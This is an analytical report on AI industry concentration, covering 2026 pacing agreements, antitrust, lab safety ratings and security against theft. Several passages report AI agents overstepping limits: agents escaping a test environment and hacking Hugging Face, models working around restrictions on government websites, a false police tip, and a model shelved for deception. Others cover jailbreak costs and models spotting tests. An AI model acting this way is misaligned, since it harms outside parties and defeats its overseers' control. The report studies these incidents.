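Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, independent testers who work inside a lab with nearly the same access as an employee, could reveal progress before release. To do this, the evaluators would have to let rivals know how fast the lab is moving, not just report that its safeguards work.

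### What the labs did in 2026

The year's events partly tested this theory. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace at the frontier. His two main reasons were that AI's role in improving its own successors had grown quickly since the summer, and that in July more than 1,200 AI agents had escaped an OpenAI test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him within hours. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs, which rarely agree, all endorsed slower development within nine hours. In July, employees of these labs had asked for government help with pacing.

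Altman's endorsement is not yet an agreement to slow down. His most concrete promise was to give independent evaluators employee-level access, as Anthropic was doing. That could eventually help reveal hidden progress, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to any particular speed.

A formal document followed on 29 September, when President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Five of them build frontier models. Nvidia sells the chips, so it has a commercial interest in fast development. The accord calls for four layers of control:

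1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including the risk that they break into outside systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this work and receives the reports.

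The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord sets no limit on the speed of development and no penalty for companies that ignore it. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes its terms as an instruction to press ahead and self-police, and reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start". OpenAI introduced many new products the same day.

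The accord shows that an agreement with very few signatories can cover most of the American frontier. It does less to meet the other conditions. Outside auditors make a lab's conduct more visible, but they report to that lab's board, and a rival may never see what they find. An earlier arrangement is even harder to observe. In August the major companies accepted a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models, but the administration doesn't plan to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

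Anthropic took the clearest step to slow down, and did so alone. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted to improve alignment and to better secure the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He calls the delay very substantial in a race where American labs are seldom more than a few months apart.

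Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run will probably postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median postponement of two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so researchers can spend the six weeks improving the methods that the run will use.

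Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research, made as an experiment, may matter more. The AI Futures Project estimates that if this wait applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposed legislation would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, but comparing them suggests that a recurring delay in the process that speeds up research achieves more than a single longer delay to one of its products.

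In Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, a firm interested only in profit would not slow down alone against a rival that is sure to race. Anthropic may be willing to give up some profit for safety, may hope that others will follow, or may have found a delay with little downside. Either of the first two explanations would be encouraging for a wider agreement. The small effect on capabilities is some evidence for the third, although the company risked losing part of its lead. It is too soon to know whether rivals will slow down too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that OpenAI also wants to pace.

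### Cooperation that slows nobody down

Labs have cooperated for longer on matters that do little to reduce their lead. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 the forum's members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models.

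In the same year, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. In one of OpenAI's tests for invented facts, Anthropic's models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more errors. Each company learned something it could not have learned by testing only its own models. But the models were already public, so neither lab learned what the other had in development, and the exchange did not shorten the lag that makes a pacing agreement fragile.

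Researchers from rival labs also write papers together. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which had contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, looked at models that reason in ordinary language before they answer. Developers can read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but some changes in training could make it unreadable or misleading. The paper urged developers to consider this risk when they choose how to train a model. Joint research can therefore lead to calls for restraint, since a lab that followed this advice might have to give up a more efficient method.

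Shared professional circles probably explain part of this cooperation. Researchers who once worked at the same lab can easily check each other's results or propose a joint paper. The job market also connects labs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. This is his own account of a strategy he favours, but the mechanism is plausible when a few hundred people are so hard to replace. It also depends on competition for staff, which would disappear if one lab employed everyone.

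The same circles explain the September calls less well. Altman, Musk and Amodei had known one another for years and had spent much of that time feuding, but by September they had new evidence of danger, including the Hugging Face incident. In Askell and colleagues' terms, the leaders had become more aware of how bad the result would be for everyone if nobody took care. Professional ties also don't require a small number of labs, since people who trained together could cooperate across ten companies as well as across four, although an agreement among ten would need more trust.

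### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing a test for dangerous behaviour is unlikely to break that rule. A joint promise to release models more slowly is much riskier, because it limits what customers can buy and could keep prices high. Askell and colleagues distinguish between agreeing on a level of safety and agreeing to stop competing, but a pacing agreement is hard to place in either category, because its purpose is to restrict the speed of research.

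Good intentions may not protect the labs from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court did not accept this as a defence. Competitors who claim to cooperate in the public interest can also give grounds for suspicion. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay those controls, and the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing.

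In his September essay, Amodei therefore asked governments to give safety coordination legal support so that it would not lead to antitrust action. The White House Accord changed no statute. Without new legal protection, the legally safest options for a lab are to slow down on its own, as Anthropic did, or to follow a rule the government imposes on everyone. A voluntary pact between a few dominant labs carries the most legal risk. Critics also worry that government help with pacing would protect the leading firms' profits, and this worry is stronger when there are few firms.

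### Labs outside the agreement

No Chinese lab signed the accord. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale in early December. Epoch AI's estimate of a longer gap covered only hacking ability. Both comparisons exclude any models the leading labs have not released.

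The length of their lead limits how long American labs can jointly slow down without losing first place. If they moved at half speed while everyone else kept their current pace, a three-month lead would last six months and a twelve-month lead two years. Followers might slow down too, to the extent that they copy the leaders' methods or train on the output of their models. But a later agreement can't withdraw an open-weight model that has already reached a dangerous level, because its developer can't recall the copies.

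How serious this limit is depends on how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland expects making the risk very small to take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. An agreement among a few American companies could provide much of the time if the research needs an extra year, but if it needs a decade, those companies can't provide it by themselves, however few they are. So far the American and Chinese governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help build trust but does not limit what either country develops.

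## Whether established labs have better safety practices than newer ones

Without a binding agreement, each lab decides for itself how carefully to test and guard its models. People who think concentration helps safety expect established labs to be more careful. A lab with many skilled people and a large income can afford a safety team, thorough testing and written policies, and its staff can teach new colleagues to take these seriously. A newcomer trying to catch up has a reason to skip these measures.

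Ratings of AI companies seem to support the claim that established labs have better safety practices than newer ones. In the best-known rating, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind get the best marks, and three companies that started in 2023 get the worst. But even the best marks are mediocre, and some of the world's largest technology companies score little better than start-ups. Raters also mostly see what companies choose to publish.

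### What the ratings measure

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents, test results and news reports up to 3 June. It also sent each company a survey, and five responded.

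Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew best. They graded against a fixed standard instead of ranking the companies, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute turned the letters into numbers, with 4.0 for an A, 2.0 for a C and 0 for an F. It averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

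In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined only safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks and when they would stop development. The researchers, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

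The table also shows which companies kept their pledge at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish such a framework. The earlier index scores come from two Future of Life Institute reports, *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Report* (December 2025).

| Company | Founded | Index, July 2025 | Index, December 2025 | Index, July 2026 | Framework score, 2025 | Seoul pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
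| Anthropic | 2021 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 (C+) | 34% | Kept |
| OpenAI | 2015 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 (C) | 33% | Kept |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 (C) | 20% | Kept |
| Meta | 2004 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 (D+) | 21% | Kept |
| Z.ai | 2019 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 (D-) | No framework | Not kept |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | Not rated | 0.98 | 0.87 (D-) | No framework | Did not sign |
| xAI | 2023 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 (F) | 16% | Kept |
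| DeepSeek | 2023 | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 (F) | No framework | Did not sign |
| Mistral | 2023 | Not rated | Not rated | 0.33 (F) | No framework | Not kept |

Small differences in index scores mean little. DeepSeek's score, for example, rose 0.65 points in one edition and fell 0.55 in the next. Scores also depend partly on cooperation with the institute. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement against superintelligence that the institute organised. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims or see how much they spend on protecting their models.

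Anthropic and OpenAI lead both ratings, but Google DeepMind's placement differs. Stelling and colleagues put it just below Meta because Meta's framework sets out specific threat scenarios, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording. The index also counts safety research and testing, where Google DeepMind has a longer record.

### Leaders, latecomers and start-ups

Anthropic has the highest grade in four of the six domains and shares the top grade in the other two. It and the other two leaders, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, still have large gaps in their practices. The panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ for existential safety and Google DeepMind a D, and found that none of the three had an explicit strategy for keeping control of much more capable systems. No company in the index had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. OpenAI disclosed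 that outside testers finished their work only after its staff had used the model widely.

Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI), large firms that joined the frontier later, have moved in opposite directions. Meta got an F in the index's first edition in 2024, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. It has since published a fuller framework and risen to fourth place, although the panel criticised it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee.

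xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the latest edition, and the institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Its conduct has also fallen short of its written promises. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the evaluation results it had promised to share. A draft of its framework had set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits for hacking, and the final version, which xAI published the following month, left the limits out.

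None of the three Chinese companies in the index has published a safety framework. The institute warns against reading this as simple neglect, because Chinese companies must follow rules on matters such as security assessments before release and have less reason to make voluntary pledges. Those rules do not yet explicitly cover catastrophic risks from frontier models. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did better on current harms, a category that includes standard safety tests. Both got a C- in that category, while Meta got a D-.

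Start-ups with well-known founders provide the most direct evidence of whether people take good safety practices with them when they leave a large lab, and that evidence is mixed. Anthropic now scores higher in the index than OpenAI, the company its founders left. Mistral, whose founders came from DeepMind and Meta, has the lowest score, and its leaders play down the risks of frontier AI.

A co-founder of DeepMind helped start Inflection AI, which signed the Seoul pledge but had published no framework by the end of 2025. Cohere's chief executive co-invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The company did publish a framework, but it got 8%, the lowest of the twelve scores. Safe Superintelligence, another OpenAI offshoot, appears in neither rating.

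Some safety norms have nevertheless spread between companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies and finds that the policies share several elements, including conditions for halting development. Anthropic published the first such policy in 2023. Newer labs can therefore copy a leading lab's policy without hiring its staff, though they may not follow it, as xAI's case shows.

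### Age, size, talent and founders' beliefs

Established labs differ from newer ones in several ways, and the argument for concentration depends on which of these differences improves safety. Gathering researchers in a few labs should help if the benefit comes from having a large group of skilled people, but if it comes from the founders' beliefs, concentration helps only when researchers gather in labs whose founders' beliefs favor safety.

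A company's age alone explains little about its score. The three youngest companies have the lowest scores, but Anthropic, the next youngest, has the highest. xAI's score fell as the company grew older, although part of that fall may be because it did not answer the survey, which it had always done before.

Large companies can also score poorly. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18% for their frameworks and NVIDIA 16%, about half of Anthropic's score, though all three are far larger than Anthropic. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, came third with 24%. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so expert advice may have mattered more than the company's resources.

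Founders' beliefs probably matter, but their public statements are a poor guide to those beliefs. Elon Musk has warned about AI for years, yet his company xAI got an F, and a reviewer noted the gap between his words and the company's actions. Z.ai's chief executive signed the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. No leader of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed it, but all three companies have safety frameworks and Z.ai doesn't.

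Talent is the hardest factor to judge because neither rating counts researchers. The three leaders have many of the best researchers, but they also have founders who worried early about advanced AI, long experience at the frontier, and plenty of money. Good safety practices may also attract talent, since some researchers choose a lab for them, as Amodei says of Anthropic's recruits. xAI at least shows that a lab can have enough talent to build a frontier model without using it carefully.

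Nine companies are too few to separate these influences, especially when home country and local law also differ. For example, Meta's score rose by 0.22 points, which could be explained by its heavy recruiting in 2025, the reorganisation of its AI leadership, new requirements for safety frameworks in California and the European Union, or chance. A better test would follow safety practices at several labs before and after a large group of safety researchers moved between them.

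### Written promises and actual conduct

Even a detailed framework can bind a company only loosely. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies kept wide discretion over important steps, such as whether to pause development, and often did not say who would make the final decision. At OpenAI, for example, leaders can overrule the internal group that advises them on safety.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models come close to agreed danger levels. Some of the new promises depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's score of 34% is for its May 2025 policy, which committed it to pausing alone. It has since replaced that commitment with one to consider pausing, so its current policy would probably score lower. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges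 even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have created a durable replacement.

A company can also do more than it promised. Anthropic delayed a training run in November 2026 without waiting for its rivals, nine months after weakening its pledge.

Direct tests of models avoid some of the problems with written evidence. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, measured what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, but that an attacker could get past those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Google has one of the oldest and best-staffed AI labs, yet it did no better on this test than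 xAI, a newer lab. Four models are a small sample, and safeguards against misuse are only one part of safety.

*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how leading models behave when they act as agents, carrying out tasks on their own. Open-weight models did worst. Because these models trail the frontier, their results could reflect less investment in safety, lower capability, or both.

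Auditors with access to a lab could check whether it follows its own policies. This may soon become routine in the United States. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### Do disclosed failures mean weaker safety or better detection?

Several of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened at the labs with the best ratings. OpenAI's agents carried out the July attack on Hugging Face, and *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents also hacked into companies from a supposedly secure internal environment. The index's latest grades don't reflect these incidents because its evidence ends in early June.

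In October Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

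In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, October 2026; The Business Times, *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*, October 2026). The site marked the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

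The number of incidents a lab reports depends on how many happen, what share it detects and what share of those it discloses. Suppose a careful lab has 20 incidents in a year, detects 80% of them and discloses all of those. A careless lab has 100, detects 10% and discloses half of those. The careful lab then reports 16 incidents and the careless lab reports 5. Larger labs also run more agents, so they would report more incidents even if each agent were equally safe.

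Anthropic's report therefore can't show that its models are less safe than those of a lab that has reported nothing. It does show that Anthropic didn't reliably contain models it gave access to real websites during tests, and that it took two months to detect and report the false tip. The report is also evidence that Anthropic looked for problems and was willing to publish embarrassing ones. How quickly a lab notices an incident, and whether its own staff or an outsider finds it, are better measures of how well it detects problems than the number of incidents.

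OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of working safeguards, because the company gave up a planned product. Reuters reported the decision in September 2026 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

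The decision shows that OpenAI had tests that could detect such problems and leaders who would act on the results, but also that its training methods had produced a model with worse problems than it would accept. Shelving a release does not remove the dangers of developing the model or using it internally, and that summer embedded evaluators found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents.

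OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety than failing one is of danger, since a model may behave well only because it recognises the test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that models have become better at telling tests from real use. To judge whether OpenAI had fixed the problems or only made them harder to detect, outsiders would need to know how it changed the model.

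A small start-up might have missed the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra or been unable to afford the delay. This is the best case for the view that established labs are safer, but it depends on one company's account, and there is no decision by a newcomer to compare it with.

### How much concentration could raise standards

The ratings support the claim that today's leading labs, taken together, have better documented safety practices than most newer ones. They don't show that bringing more researchers into those labs would improve their practices.

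Concentration could still move more frontier work to the better labs. Weighting the index scores of the five American labs by Epoch AI's estimates of their computing power gives an average of 1.96, about a C. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept their present practices and took over all of Meta's and xAI's computing power, in proportion to their own, the average would rise to 2.29, about a C+. This rough calculation treats letter grades as measurements and ignores how the loss of the weaker rivals might change racing pressure or the commercial rewards for safety.

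An average also matters less when an attacker can choose which model to use. In FAR.AI's test, if xAI had closed, an attacker could still have used Gemini 3.1 Pro at almost as low a cost. Stopping this kind of misuse would require adequate safeguards at every lab whose model is capable enough to help, however many labs there were.

Labs could improve their safety standards more by copying each other's provisions than by merging. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' provisions for each criterion would score 54%, compared with 34% for Anthropic and a median of 18%. Many of those provisions come from outside the three leading labs. G42 scored highest for its management risk committee and its external audits, NVIDIA for building awareness of risk into daily work, and Microsoft for internal audit. A smaller field might have produced fewer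 good provisions to copy, and a law could require all the labs to adopt the best ones without concentrating researchers in fewer labs.

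## How concentration changes the risk of theft and leaks

A lab's safety policy can't protect the public from a stolen model, because the thief can run it without the lab's safeguards. Supporters of concentration argue that a few large labs are easier to guard than many small ones, because every lab needs its own defences and any of them can fail. But merging labs doesn't by itself reduce the number of people who need access, and the best-documented cases of theft and leaks at AI companies involve employees.

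### What a thief could take

A lab's most valuable file holds the weights of its best model. The American research organisation RAND explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the weights are the product of everything expensive about training, including computing power, data and technique. A thief who has them needs only enough computing power to run the model and its architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which the weights may reveal. By early 2024, RAND knew of one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model had leaked irreversibly. The models belonged to Meta and Mistral.

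A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which helps defenders because a lab can watch for a transfer that large. The architecture is much smaller, and an engineer can memorize it and leave the building with it.

The same is true of much of a lab's know-how. In a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consider how to protect the techniques that make models better or cheaper. These exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, often all at once. Some are tens of thousands of lines long, but others can be explained in a short conversation. Experts at the report's workshop said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

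From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance about every eight months. On that trend, a rival that stole a year's worth of methods would gain about as much as it would from tripling its computing power.

Stolen weights are useful immediately, even to a criminal group that could never train a model. Know-how helps a thief build a series of better models, but only a thief with chips, data and engineers, usually a rival company or a state. A stolen model also loses value quickly. If open-weight models trail the frontier by three to seven months, a criminal who wants a capable model without safeguards can often wait for one. The most serious thefts are therefore of models that labs have not released, or of methods that would help a well-resourced rival catch up.

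### RAND's five security levels

The 2024 report introduced five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attackers a lab could probably stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added five matching levels for know-how.

| Level | Attackers the lab could probably stop | What protecting know-how involves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Common industry practice, with some limits on who knows what |
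| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Formal classification of data, an insider-threat programme, separated networks |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | Isolated facilities, government-standard vetting, limits on researchers' travel and communication |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies | The same kinds of measures, applied more strictly |

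Labs don't publish a verified security level, so we can only infer their position in 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that most frontier developers might already be taking the measures at the lower levels. They think labs could begin to put level 3 in place now, but that parts of levels 4 and 5 may be impossible without government help. In *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker said that model weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own machines, but expected labs to confine them to data centres.

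The top level, SL5, looks distant. The first version of a detailed standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the American think tank IFP, Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 study, calls for a national effort to reach that level. Anthropic said it was delaying its next training run partly to protect its weights better, which suggests that even the lab with the best safety ratings saw room for improvement. A reasonable guess is that the leading labs meet level 2 and much of level 3, and that none could keep out a determined major state.

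The levels may also be harder to maintain than they were in 2024. Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with few resources more dangerous. A criminal group with a good hacking model might then carry out attacks that only a state agency could before, so a lab would need stronger defences to stay at the same level.

### Exposure from labs and exposure from staff

Hadshar and Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) examines how merging all Western AGI development into one project would affect the risk of theft. Its reasoning also applies to smaller mergers. It starts with the attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker could get in.

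Part of the attack surface grows with the number of projects, because each has its own security systems and may have its own models to protect. Merging projects reduces this part. Another part grows with the number of people and buildings, so a merged project that hires heavily could end up with a larger attack surface than the separate projects had combined.

An example with invented rates shows how the two parts combine. Suppose in some period each lab has a 5% chance of a breach through its systems, and each employee has a 0.1% chance of causing one. If these events are independent, the chance of at least one breach across *k* labs with *n* employees in total is 1 − 0.95^*k* × 0.999^*n*. The last column of the table assumes that the labs divide all valuable secrets equally, with no overlap, and that a breach exposes all of a lab's secrets.

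| Arrangement | Chance of at least one breach | Expected share of all secrets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs of 100 people | 36.5% | 14.0% |
| One lab of 300 people | 29.6% | 29.6% |
| One lab of 1,000 people | 65.1% | 65.1% |

Merging the three labs without hiring anyone lowers the chance of a breach by about seven percentage points. At these rates, running a separate lab adds as much risk as employing about 51 more people, so having two fewer labs offsets the risk of about 102 more employees. If the merged lab grows beyond about 402 people, a breach becomes more likely than it was with the three small labs.

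A breach of the merged lab also does more damage, because that lab holds all the secrets. With three separate labs, a thief usually gets one lab's secrets, and the chance of losing all three sets is about 0.3%. The merger therefore makes a breach less likely but doubles the expected loss.

Which column matters depends on the threat. Someone who wants to misuse a powerful model needs only one, and any of the three labs' models might do, so the chance of at least one breach is the better measure. The merger lowers that chance as long as staff numbers stay down. A state that wants to overtake the whole American industry would gain more by stealing from a lab that held everyone's methods. In practice the labs' methods overlap because staff move between them, so the second column overstates how much dividing secrets protects them.

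The rates are fixed in the example, but Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to lower them in some ways and raise them in others. A single project would have more money for security and probably better access to the government's own defences. If that halved both rates, the merged lab of 300 would face a 16.1% chance of a breach. But a single project would be a more attractive target, and foreign governments might attack it harder and sooner, before its defences were ready. If stronger attackers doubled both rates, the chance would be 50.6%, well above the figure for three separate labs. Soviet spies worked at Los Alamos despite the atomic bomb project's wartime security.

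These effects may differ between thieves. Better defences would keep out many criminals and weaker states, and trying harder would help them little. China has the skill to keep trying, and would have more reason to if one project held the whole American lead. Hadshar and Davidson therefore think merging projects is more likely to stop dangerous models from spreading widely than to stop China from stealing them.

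Labs could also become more secure without merging. The government could require high security standards at several labs or protect them itself, and cheaper security technology would help them all. If every lab could reach level 4 with government help, the security case for merging them would be much weaker.

### Employees as a route out

The most thoroughly documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The files covered the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. While at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. He told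 potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood. Ding was sentenced to one day short of a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing. In October the United States imposed sanctions on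 his company and four entities linked to a Chinese start-up investor.

The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. This makes the case more worrying for the security of large labs, because a trained spy with the same access could presumably have done better. Ding didn't need to break into anything, and he kept copying for almost a year at one of the world's richest technology companies.

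Labs can also lose know-how through ordinary hiring, and the law does little to stop it. xAI sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that OpenAI had poached its staff and encouraged them to bring secrets, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. She wrote that xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at about the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

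xAI tried again with a narrower claim about a presentation that one of its engineers, Xuechen Li, gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed that version for good in June. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports her reasoning that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, and that a ruling for xAI could make any such question a legal risk. Li never worked for OpenAI, according to the company. He denies wrongdoing in a separate suit that xAI has brought against him.

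The ruling doesn't make it legal to take files, but it leaves researchers wide room to use what they have learned. A single merged lab would close this route between domestic rivals, since researchers would have no other lab nearby to join. The safety benefit is smaller than the commercial one. When know-how passes from one American lab to another, it mainly changes how closely matched they are, and the race models give conflicting results on whether being closely matched makes labs more careful.

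Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*, reports that OpenAI alleges a former employee sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts and then pitched the device to Apple. The dispute has little to do with AI safety, but if the allegation is true, it shows that a frontier lab's staff could move confidential files out by ordinary means.

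A more serious case began on 30 September 2026, when OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research and the company's technical progress, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). In October prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer since July 2025, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. OpenAI dismissed him. The company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data, according to Tucker's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026).

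Prosecutors have since alleged that Alfozan uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). His lawyer's motion for release argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that they were still investigating, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). In November a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. His trial is due to start on 20 January, so no court has yet decided who planted the recorder or why.

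The recorder shows that someone thought it worth the risk to listen to OpenAI's executives instead of attacking its servers. Encrypting weights does not protect against eavesdropping. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated the use of human sources as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the strongest states.

None of these public cases involves the theft of a frontier model's weights. Labs may guard weights better than documents and conversations, or such thefts may have gone undetected. The most skilled state agencies are also the least likely to appear in court records. The cases are good evidence that information leaves labs through employees, but they can't establish how often states get in by other means.

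### Secrecy and scrutiny

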